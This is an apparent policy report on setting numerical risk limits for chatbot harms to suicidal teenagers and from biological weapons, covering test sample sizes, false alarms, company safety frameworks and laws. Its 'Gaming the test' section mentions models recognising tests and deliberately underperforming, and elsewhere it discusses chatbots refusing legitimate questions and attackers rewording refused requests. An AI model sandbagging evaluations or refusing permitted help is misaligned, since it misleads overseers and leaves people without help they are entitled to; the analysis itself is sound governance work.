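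A limit also has to be stricter if it covers fewer ways of causing harm. Koessler and colleagues describe how American regulators of rocket launches replaced three separate limits of 30 in a million, for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast, with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. This left the total almost unchanged. The limit for each company likewise has to be stricter if there are more companies, because, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) points out, society accepts the risk from all AI companies together. If ten companies each used up the biological draft's whole allowance, the combined chance of an attack would be about 1 in 1,000 a year.

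The biological draft's baseline excludes chatbots because a baseline that included them would rise with every release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares this problem to a frog in slowly heating water. If each new model added only 5% to the risk from the one before, twenty releases would multiply the risk by 2.7.

### Choosing the levels

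Regulators could copy a risk limit from another industry. The American nuclear safety goal is to add at most 0.1% to the risk people already face. Applied to a yearly teenage suicide rate of about 10 in 100,000, it would allow one added death a year among 10 million teenage users. A study would need about 157 billion teenagers in each group to detect that increase. Koessler and colleagues found that many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to 1 in a million a year, which would allow ten added deaths among the same users, still far too few to detect.

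The suicide draft therefore limits bad replies, but a regulator could still derive the limit from a number of deaths. Suppose 100,000 of the 10 million teenagers are at serious risk, and each has ten conversations a year that show it. Suppose also that a forbidden reply raises a teenager's chance of dying by 1 in 100. One added death a year then corresponds to 100 bad conversations out of a million, or 1 in 10,000. Nobody has measured this added risk, and if it were actually 1 in 1,000, the limit could be ten times looser for the same number of deaths.

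For biological weapons, the closest precedents are limits on accidents that kill many people at once. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists such limits from an earlier survey of industries and countries. For events that kill 1,000 or more people, the maximum tolerable frequency ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year. Britain's Health and Safety Executive set the loosest limit in 1991 and later made it ten times stricter. The strictest was a Czech limit for hazardous facilities.

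The biological draft uses the loosest figure, but the risk still exceeds it under fairly ordinary assumptions. If there is one attempt every ten years and a chatbot adds one percentage point to the chance of success, it adds 0.001 attacks a year, ten times the limit. If both numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, the average of the range is about 0.007, seventy times the limit. In either case, the company could release the model only if safeguards removed most of that risk.

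Other industries' figures are a weak basis for choosing a limit. According to a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues, a British limit for transporting dangerous substances treats a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths as unacceptable, while a Swiss limit for tunnels and fixed installations sets the line at 1 in a billion. A regulator could justify almost any level by choosing which country to copy. Anderson-Samways and colleagues cite research that estimates the yearly chance of a biological attack killing more than 1,000 people, without any help from AI, at above 1%. By that estimate, the total risk already exceeded 1 in 10,000 before chatbots existed, so a limit at that level only makes sense for the risk chatbots add.

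They object to limits set relative to the baseline, such as a rule that AI should not become as large a source of risk as everything else combined. If other advances in biotechnology raised the non-AI risk from 1% to 10% a year, the rule would let the risk from AI rise to 10% as well. A company could also pick the published baseline estimate that allowed the most risk.

### What a clean test proves

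If a chatbot gives a forbidden reply in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that it gives none in *n* independent test conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A tester needs 30,000 conversations with no failures to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. A clinician who took ten minutes to read each conversation would need 5,000 hours.

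Existing tests are much smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same calculation to public sets of prompts designed to make models misbehave. The largest has 2,100 prompts, so a perfect score shows only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 700. A model that fails an average of once in 1,000 attempts would have a 73% chance of a perfect score on a set of 313 prompts.

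A requirement of zero failures can also reject good products. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the rate the draft allows, would have a 78% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 conversations. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 285,000. The regulator could allow one failure, but then the tester would need about 47,000 conversations to support the same claim. Either way, the sample size has to be fixed in advance, or a tester could stop when the results look favorable.

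The formula works only if the test conversations resemble a random sample of real ones, so it would not apply to 30 questions asked 1,000 times each. The sample also has to include the situations where safeguards are weakest. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT may correctly mention a suicide hotline at first, then give an answer that violates its safeguards after many messages. A test of short exchanges would miss this.

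Extrapolating from a smaller test requires fewer queries but is much less precise. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) compares two methods that use 100 to 1,000 test queries to predict the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. Even the better method was typically wrong by a factor of five or more. That might be accurate enough to identify a model that needs a larger test, but not to decide whether a model is just below a limit.

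The biological weapons draft limits attacks, so no number of clean conversations would settle whether the company had complied. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), on AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks, observes that a clean record limits overall risk only through "a model of what failures cost". The biological draft needs such a model to estimate how many deaths a filter's failures would cause, and the suicide draft needed one to choose its level.

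Whether a model passes can depend on how much confidence the rule requires, even when everyone accepts the data. Raman and colleagues distinguish between requiring the average uplift to be below a limit and requiring the same of the upper end of its confidence interval. In the largest laboratory trial of novices, the average gain was below five percentage points but the interval ran up to about seven, so the models would have met a five-point limit on the first test and failed it on the second. In such cases, Raman and colleagues recommend collecting more data, which for that trial would mean recruiting hundreds more people for eight weeks.

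### False alarms and refusals

A chatbot could satisfy both drafts by refusing to discuss suicide or biology at all, so the drafts also need limits on over-refusal. The right limit depends on how many people a safeguard affects by mistake.

Suppose a million people use a chatbot in a week and 0.15% of them, the share OpenAI estimated, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is 1,500 people. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else produces 1,350 correct alarms and 9,985 false ones, so about 88% of its alarms are false. The company can make it more or less sensitive:

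| Setting | At-risk users caught | At-risk users missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 1,050 | 450 | 999 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 |
| Catches 98%, wrongly flags 5% | 1,470 | 30 | 49,925 |

Moving from the first setting to the second adds about 30 false alarms for each extra person caught, and moving from the second to the third adds about 333. Whether either change is worthwhile depends on what the company does after an alarm. If the chatbot only asks how the user is feeling, 333 unnecessary questions may be acceptable to reach one more suicidal person. If the company alerts parents or blocks the account, that many false alarms could do a great deal of damage. A company could use a sensitive setting for asking the question and a stricter one for alerting parents or blocking the account.

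OpenAI reported the opposite error in August 2025. It said that some content that should have been blocked got through because its detector rated the severity too low, and that it was adjusting the detector's thresholds. It did not publish the new thresholds or how many false alarms they caused, so outsiders could not judge the trade-off.

When a chatbot refuses to answer a suicidal teenager, any harm from the refusal falls on the person the rule is meant to protect. Most young Americans who asked chatbots for mental health advice in 2025 had not discussed it with anyone, and a refusal might end the only conversation they were willing to have. Other teenagers ask about suicide because they are worried about a friend or have an essay to write. The suicide draft could therefore require the chatbot to keep talking and offer a way to reach human help in at least 95% of test conversations with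 at-risk minors.

Refusals to biologists do more of their harm to people outside the conversation, such as patients who wait longer for a treatment. Malicious users are also much rarer than suicidal ones. If ten in a million biology users meant harm, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would stop nine attackers and flag about 10,000 innocent people, or roughly 1,100 for each attacker stopped. A regulator might accept that ratio because one attack could kill thousands. But if a filter wrongly blocked 1% of questions, a biologist who asked 50 a day would be blocked every other day on average, and might switch to a model with weaker safeguards. Vetting reduces this problem by letting laboratories apply for fuller access, but a frightened 15-year-old can't be expected to apply.

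Companies can sometimes reduce bad answers without increasing refusals. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) describes an audit of a widely used language model that runs on people's own devices. The model confidently made things up when it should have been cautious, and it also refused unnecessarily. A model like that could improve on both counts. OpenAI trains its models to give a partial or general answer when a full one would be unsafe. This may reduce both errors, but testers then have to decide whether a partial answer counts as a refusal.

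### From a tolerance to indicators

A company's engineers can't look up this year's added chance of an attack. They need to know which test scores should worry them and how strong the safeguards have to be. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, propose a way to work this out:

1. A regulator, or the company if no regulator has done so, sets a risk tolerance, which is another name for a risk threshold.
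2. Experts describe the steps that lead from the model to the harm and estimate the probability of each.
3. They choose a key risk indicator, something measurable that stands in for the danger, such as a score on a test of relevant skills.
4. They choose a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work.
5. For each level of the first indicator, they calculate the minimum level of the second that keeps the risk within the tolerance.

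Campos and colleagues give a fictional example from cybersecurity. If a model scores 60% on a particular hacking test, the company must protect it to a specified security level to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. The company can work out any one of the risk tolerance, the model's score and the strength of the safeguards from the other two.

For the biological draft, with one attempt every ten years, the calculation is:

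0.1 × added chance of success × share of attackers the safeguards fail to stop ≤ 0.0001

| Chance of success the model would add without safeguards | Share of attackers the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | None |
| 1 point | 90% |
| 5 points | 98% |
| 10 points | 99% |

These are central guesses. The draft requires using the average, and if both the number of attempts and the added chance are uncertain by a factor of ten, the 90% in the second row rises to almost 99%. The numbers in the second column are also hard to measure, because a filter's refusal rate is not the share of attackers it stops.

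The same method works for suicide, where the risk indicator could be the number of conversations with at-risk minors. If a new feature made the chatbot a popular confidant and that number rose tenfold, added deaths would also rise tenfold at a fixed failure rate. To keep them the same, the company would have to cut the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, and the clean test would then need 300,000 conversations.

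Campos and colleagues say that a company that can't reach the required level of safeguards must stop development until it can. That is a strict rule for such uncertain estimates. They admit that current methods make it hard to quantify how a model's abilities affect the risk, and that their example is only illustrative. But a company that sets a capability threshold without calculating the risk still relies on an assumption about how the capability leads to harm, and nobody else can check that assumption.

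### How much weight the estimates can bear

Koessler and colleagues give five arguments for risk thresholds. A limit on harm addresses what society cares about, whereas a model can exceed a capability threshold without being dangerous. A risk threshold also lets regulators compare different risks in the same unit. It requires companies to act on their estimates. It makes it harder for a company to see its results first and then decide they are acceptable. And it leaves companies free to find better safeguards, so the rule doesn't go out of date when the technology changes.

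The argument about a common unit is the most relevant to these two harms, but it is weaker than it first appears. In the biological example, 0.001 attacks a year that each kill 10,000 people come to ten expected deaths a year, the same number as ten added suicides. Ten suicides among 10 million users is a risk of 1 in a million per user, which many regulators accept for individuals. But 0.001 attacks a year is ten times the loosest limit for mass deaths. Counting deaths reveals this inconsistency, but someone still has to decide whether 10,000 deaths at once are worse than 10,000 separate ones.

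Koessler and colleagues list four problems with risk thresholds: the risks are hard to estimate, a general-purpose model can do many different things, there is an incentive to produce low estimates, and people disagree morally about where to set the level. They consider the difficulty of estimation the most serious. They respond to the moral disagreement by pointing out that every release already involves such a judgement, which is true but doesn't make the estimates any better. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, relying mainly on the capability thresholds, and letting risk estimates inform decisions without dictating them.

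Experts seem to share this caution. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds had the highest average, 1.56. Respondents also agreed that a company should further examine a system that exceeded a risk threshold (1.49). But agreement and disagreement balanced out (0.00) on whether exceeding one should automatically prevent release, mainly because respondents distrusted the estimates. The survey had no question on whether thresholds were the right tool, so it may overstate support for them.

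On this view, the biological draft's automatic ban is too rigid. After a breach, the company could instead have to notify the regulator, pay for an independent estimate and wait for permission. The suicide draft can support a firmer response because a tester can count forbidden replies. But a single failure in 30,000 conversations would be a poor reason to withdraw a chatbot that might be well within the limit.

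### Gaming the test

Once a test result decides whether a company can sell a product, the company has a reason to improve the result by any means available. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Schuett and colleagues found strong agreement that thresholds face this problem (1.20) and that companies may play down risks to stay within them (1.44).

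The simplest way to game the test is to take it repeatedly. A chatbot that gives a harmful response in exactly 1 in 10,000 conversations, the limit, has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 conversations without one. A company that tested 20 slightly different versions of it would have a 64% chance that at least one passed, and could release that one. The regulator can prevent this by requiring companies to register every test before it begins and report all the results.

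A company could also train its model on the test conversations, or on close imitations of them. The model might learn to give a hotline number whenever a prompt resembled the test and still fail a teenager who wrote differently. Testers can keep their conversations secret and replace them regularly, but then the results are harder to compare from year to year. Checking a sample of real conversations is a better safeguard, since a company can't improve those without improving the product. Raman and colleagues add that a model might recognise a test and deliberately underperform, making its dangerous skills appear weaker than they are.

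Risk estimates are easier to manipulate than test scores because they depend so much on judgement. Halving the assumed number of attempts in the biological draft halves the estimated risk, and nobody could prove the new number wrong. Koessler and colleagues suggest having a different assessor estimate each step of an attack, so that no one person can steer the total. They also suggest that regulators may have to make their own estimates. For the same reason, someone other than the company does the measuring in the drafts.

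A threshold can also discourage measurement. If any detectable uplift led to a ban, companies would have a reason to run small trials that were unlikely to detect it. Raman and colleagues therefore recommend that a small increase should prompt closer study without counting as a breach.

### Requiring safeguards instead

A regulator could require certain safeguards instead of estimating risk. For suicide, these might include age checks, referral to a crisis line and tests of long conversations. For biological weapons, they might include filters on dangerous questions and vetting of researchers who want fuller access. An inspector could confirm in a few days that a company had all of these.

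A company can have every required safeguard and still sell a dangerous product. In the failure OpenAI described, ChatGPT mentioned a hotline but later gave an answer it should not have. That conversation would have complied with a rule that required only a referral. Fixed requirements can also become outdated. If a regulator had required in 2023 that chatbots refuse all discussion of self-harm, companies might have had to wait for a rule change before offering something better.

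Despite these weaknesses, required safeguards are the more practical starting point for both harms, because a regulator could enforce them before anyone can reliably estimate the deaths. The regulator could then use limits on failure rates to check whether the safeguards work. For biological weapons, where even a low failure rate leaves most of the risk uncertain, Raman and colleagues advise leaving a margin of safety and aiming for "good, not perfect" thresholds.

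A regulator that requires safeguards still has to decide how often they may fail. A company whose age check missed one minor in three would comply with a rule that only required an age check. If the regulator added that the check could miss at most one minor in twenty, it would have set a threshold, and would have to decide who measures the failure rate, on which users, and with how much confidence.

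## Limits set by the companies themselves

The companies that make chatbots currently answer most of these questions themselves. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised stricter safeguards for any model that reached certain levels of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI adopted a similar document that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024.

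Days later, at a summit in Seoul, leading AI developers signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, define the point at which severe risks from a model would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and explain how it had chosen that point. In the extreme, it would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that threshold. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that companies were supposed to set these thresholds "with input from trusted actors". The commitments largely let each company decide whom to ask.

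Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six others that had promised one but not published it, including the French company Mistral AI. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither promised a framework nor published one.

### The biological levels

The table paraphrases the biological levels in five frameworks. Most of them also cover chemical weapons.

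| Framework | Level | What reaching it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | Filters on dangerous questions, vetting of exempt users, continual testing of the safeguards, protection of the model against theft |
| | Replaces the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon as deadly as COVID-19 or worse | Protections at least as strong, applied to more uses, plus advice to policymakers on detecting such threats |
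| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | "High": gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Safeguards before release |
| | "Critical": enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole job without people | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified strong enough safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Helps with such weapons enough to heighten the risk of severe harm | A plan to reduce the risk, and no release until the company has addressed it |
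| Meta, version 1.1 (July 2025) | Gives significant help towards a catastrophe | No release |
| | Makes possible a catastrophe that would not be possible without it | A halt to development |
| xAI (August 2025) | Answers 1 in 20 or more restricted questions about biology and chemistry | No specified safeguard |

None of the five states what probability of catastrophe the company would consider unacceptable. OpenAI defines a severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't specify a probability. An attack that killed 5,000 people would meet the definition whether its yearly chance was 1 in 100, which means 50 expected deaths a year, or 1 in a million, which means one expected death every 200 years.

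Some companies are more precise about the baseline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) compares its higher level with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares its High level with the tools available in 2021. Fixed dates stop the baseline from rising with each new release, but they don't settle how much help beyond that baseline counts as "significant" or "meaningful".

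xAI has the only number in the table, and it is a failure-rate threshold. The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that Tegmark chairs, found in a comparison of frameworks that xAI had tied the number to no particular attack scenario or safeguard. The number is also less strict than it sounds. If an attacker could reword a refused question and have an independent 5% chance of an answer each time, 14 attempts would give slightly better than even odds of getting one. Still, an outsider with the same questions, which SecureBio helped to develop, could check whether xAI had met its limit. If GPT-5.6 Sol refused no more of them than the 66% it refused in SecureBio's own test, it would be far over that limit, but OpenAI's framework contains no such figure.

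Even the companies have trouble telling when a model has reached a given level. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where quick tests could no longer show that the risk from its models was low but didn't show that it was high either. By the time a long laboratory trial finishes, more powerful models are available. Anthropic therefore applies the stricter safeguards whenever it is unsure. This is cautious, but it means that the company decides when the rule takes effect by its own judgement rather than by a test result.

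### Where suicide and self-harm fall

The levels in these frameworks do not cover a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide. Anthropic restricts its policy to catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. It deals with other harms through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Suicides could in principle count as severe if OpenAI added separate deaths together. Among 100 million teenage users, a 20% rise in the suicide rate would mean about 2,000 more deaths a year. But the risk might not count as novel, because people encouraged one another to self-harm long before chatbots existed.

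The first version of OpenAI's framework came closer to covering it. That version tracked persuasion, and a model would have reached the top level if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would handle it in other ways, including through its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found the company's reasons unconvincing. Google DeepMind's framework includes a level for harmful manipulation, but that level is exploratory and, like the company's other levels, concerns harm on a severe scale.

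Three other kinds of document cover self-harm. A usage policy lists what users may not do with the chatbot, which is of little help when the user is the person in danger. The Model Spec describes how a model should reply, and the clinicians' guides described earlier let OpenAI grade replies against that description. System cards give test results. OpenAI released a version of GPT-5 that gave acceptable answers to only 80.5% of prompts seeking self-harm instructions, so if OpenAI had a minimum score for release, that minimum was no higher than 80.5%.

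Companies publish failure rates for suicide but don't say what rate would stop a release. For biological weapons, they describe what would stop a release, but mostly without numbers. An outsider would therefore find it hard to show that a company had broken its own limit on either harm.

### How the companies chose

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research group SaferAI, examined how well the twelve frameworks explain such choices. They drew up 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework on every criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100%. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency. The total score gives equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the process.

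Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore did not depend on unsolved science.

The companies scored particularly low on setting an acceptable level of risk. No company stated a limit that combined severity with probability. Almost all scored 0% for seeking guidance from regulators or the public on how much risk to accept. Google DeepMind received 10% for mentioning relevant research and information shared through industry forums. The companies also scored almost nothing for explaining why their limits differed from the norms of other industries.

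The scores are based on documents, so a company that consulted people privately and didn't mention it would still get a zero. The criteria come from the framework by Campos and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the scoring, and favour the kind of numerical limits those researchers recommend. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. These limitations explain little of the near-zero scores on consultation, because a company that had consulted the public would have had good reason to say so. The study assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, but the July 2026 version doesn't state a probability either.

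According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic said in that 2025 policy that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for weapons-related abilities. It kept a list of abilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, and shared the list only with selected organisations, including the Frontier Model Forum. Keeping the list secret is reasonable if it would help an attacker. Anthropic's uncertainty is harder to reconcile with the promise companies made in Seoul to explain how they chose their thresholds, because a company can't explain much about a choice it doesn't know how to make.

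### The companies' case

Companies have information that nobody else has. OpenAI could estimate how many users show signs of suicidal planning because it can search their conversations. In September 2026, McPhillips reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that Anthropic had blocked several accounts whose activity could support weapons development. A regulator would have seen none of that activity without the company's help. This is a good reason to have companies measure the risk, but a weaker reason to let them choose the limit. Aircraft manufacturers also know their products best, but regulators decide how often a dangerous failure may occur.

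Companies can also act quickly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took more than seven years after Three Mile Island to adopt its safety goals, whereas Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Speed helps when a safeguard turns out to be too strict. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic made Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology questions in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. It kept blocking work in fields such as virology that could serve either medicine or weapons.

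If nearly all of the questions Anthropic stopped blocking were harmless, biologists gained a great deal with almost no added risk. But Anthropic made the change in the same month that it judged that Fable 5, without safeguards, could significantly help attackers. The company was free to decide by itself how many additional dangerous answers to accept in exchange for fewer refusals, and to check its own decision afterwards.

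The companies' third argument is that no regulator has given them a number to meet. Laws in California and the European Union now require some developers to have a framework, but the developers still set the levels in it themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) defends using capability thresholds in the meantime by arguing, as Koessler and colleagues do, that estimates of the risk are still unreliable.

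The Forum, whose members are AI companies, says that setting risk thresholds involves difficult value judgements and should follow "a multilateral discussion involving stakeholders from across the AI lifecycle". Elsewhere in the brief, it counts developers, deployers and regulators among those involved in the lifecycle, but it doesn't mention people who might be harmed. Newman and colleagues want a wider group that includes academia and civil society. They also doubt that industry associations can be independent when AI developers provide nearly all their funding.

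Anthropic goes further than the Forum. It says in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether each developer's safety argument is adequate. Until that happens, Anthropic's chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on most risk assessments. Outside review is compulsory only when a heavily redacted assessment covers a model capable of automating AI research, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, asks for it. A model could pass both biological levels without triggering a compulsory review.

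### Changing a limit when it binds

A company that earns money by releasing models can also rewrite the rule that would stop a release. Its reasons may be good, but outsiders often cannot check them.

The clearest case is xAI, whose draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and in August it published a final framework without them. Stelling and colleagues report this sequence but not xAI's reasons, so the timing doesn't prove that xAI dropped the thresholds because Grok 4 had exceeded them. A regulator would normally have to explain such a change.

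On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its stricter standard for preventing model theft to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. Eight days later it released Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic argued that the danger from biological weapons came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. The argument is plausible, but the timing is awkward, and Anthropic did not need anyone outside the company to approve the change.

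In February 2026 Anthropic made a much larger change. Its earlier policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models at acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The new policy separates what Anthropic promises to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the stricter safeguards are mostly in the second group. Anthropic said it made the change because the evidence of danger was ambiguous, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and one company could not meet some of the requirements by itself. It cited a RAND finding that security against the most capable governments was not currently possible.

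Anthropic also argued that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is partly persuasive, but any company could use the same argument to justify continuing. The new policy partly addresses this problem by adding requirements for any decision that Anthropic justifies by relying heavily on its competitors' behaviour. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision, and Anthropic must publish an analysis of how the comparison affected its reasoning. Anthropic said it could instead have defined the higher safeguards so loosely that they were easy to meet. Openly withdrawing its promise was more honest, but people who had relied on the promise could no longer do so.

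OpenAI may be facing a similar choice. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising its framework after its Astra model approached the Critical level for hacking. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model was the first to reach that level and would need stronger safeguards for release. The new monitoring added about 20% to the computing required, so the framework did place a real burden on the company. Who applies the framework is also disputed. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks in July, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists.

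Companies can also fail to follow rules they haven't changed. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its filters for biological weapons had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Constantin (2026) adds in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company downgraded its February assessment as a result. The lapse was less dangerous than it would have been in the public chatbot, because contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public. Anthropic reported the lapse, as its policy requires. If it had not looked, or had not reported what it found, outsiders would probably never have known.

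### The pause of November 2026

The best evidence that a company can restrain itself is Anthropic's pause in the general release of new frontier models, meaning its most advanced ones. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced on 30 November 2026 that the pause would last until the company could improve the filters that detect misuse. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying that the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic also delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, which means getting a model to behave as people intend.

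Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic had raised $81 billion in a stock market listing less than two weeks earlier, so the delay risked disappointing new shareholders. However, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the share price rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence about the cost of a pause that might last months, especially if competitors use the time to win customers.

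Amodei hopes that other companies will follow those that adopt responsible practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that such practices attract employees and customers, which puts pressure on competitors to match them. He concedes that commercial competition also pushes companies to abandon them, and he wants legislation as well.

Amodei's announcement gave no figure for how well the filters had to work. Suppose they missed 5% of dangerous requests in November and 2% in February. Anthropic could resume releases at 2% or wait for 0.5%, and either decision would be consistent with the announcement. The announcement also set no standard for replies to suicidal teenagers, who are not misusing the chatbot by asking for help.

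Anthropic had shown similar restraint earlier in 2026, when it withheld its Mythos model from general release. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called that decision commendable but warned policymakers not to assume that other developers would do the same when their models became as capable. Anthropic can also end its pause whenever it judges the filters good enough, without anyone else's approval.

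## Limits set by legislatures and regulators

Lawmakers could set the acceptable risk themselves, rather than leave it to companies, by defining a harm and stating the maximum likelihood allowed. As of December 2026, the main chatbot laws in California, New York and the European Union defined harms, some quite precisely, but none set a numerical limit on their likelihood. Under most of these laws, the company still decides what likelihood is acceptable.

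California has a law on suicide and self-harm involving companion chatbots (SB 243), a newer law that adds protections for children (SB 1119), and a law on catastrophes (SB 53). New York also has a law on companion chatbots, and its RAISE Act covers catastrophes. The EU's AI Act can apply to both harms, through different articles.

| Law | Harm | Likelihood | Who fills the gap | Status in December 2026 |
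|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Suicide and self-harm content | Not stated | The company | In force since January 2026 |
| SB 1119 | Physical and severe psychological harm to children, among others | The company must assess it | The company, with an outside auditor | Main duties begin in July 2027 |
| New York companion law | Users' suicidal thoughts and self-harm | Not stated | The company | In force since November 2025 |
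| SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | "Foreseeable and material" | The company | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53, after amendment | Much the same | The company | Begins in January 2027 |
| AI Act, systemic risk | Large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society | Not stated | The company, subject to the European Commission | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
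| AI Act, banned practices | Significant harm from exploiting a person's age or other vulnerability | "Reasonably likely" | Regulators and courts | In force since February 2025 |

### Suicide and self-harm in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars companies from offering a companion chatbot unless they maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. The law covers any system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, with exceptions such as customer service bots, so it probably includes some general assistants as well as apps sold as companions.

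The law requires a protocol but sets no limit on how often it can fail. A company could claim to comply whether its protocol failed in one conversation in ten or one in 10,000. The wording may also encourage over-refusal. From July 2027, companies must report each year on protocols that "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions". Read literally, that covers supportive replies as well as dangerous ones.

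The only figure in the yearly report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention is the number of times the company referred users to a crisis service. Two companies could each report 90,000 referrals even if one missed 10,000 of 100,000 conversations in which a user expressed suicidal thoughts and the other missed 910,000 of a million. If a company's figure rose the next year, the office couldn't tell whether more users were in crisis, the detector had improved or false alarms had increased.

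Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025 and vetoed a much stricter bill, AB 1064, within hours. The California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025) summarises the vetoed bill, which would have kept a companion chatbot from children if it was "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, among other things. A chatbot that encouraged self-harm once in a million conversations would still fail that test, and ruling out even that rate would take about three million test conversations without a failure. Newsom objected that the bill might unintentionally ban minors from using such products. His objection is fair for a limit of zero but would not apply to a limit of, say, 1 in 10,000.

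#### Adam's Law

On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents blame ChatGPT. According to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026), OpenAI supported the law.

Adam's Law is the first to address the likelihood of harm. Companies that allow children to use their chatbots must assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially modified version (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). The assessment must consider how likely users are to suffer harm (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026), and an independent auditor must check compliance, though the audit reports stay confidential. Neither account mentions a numerical limit. If the law sets none, a company could estimate that its chatbot would contribute to five deaths a year, describe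 what it had done to reduce them, and still release it.

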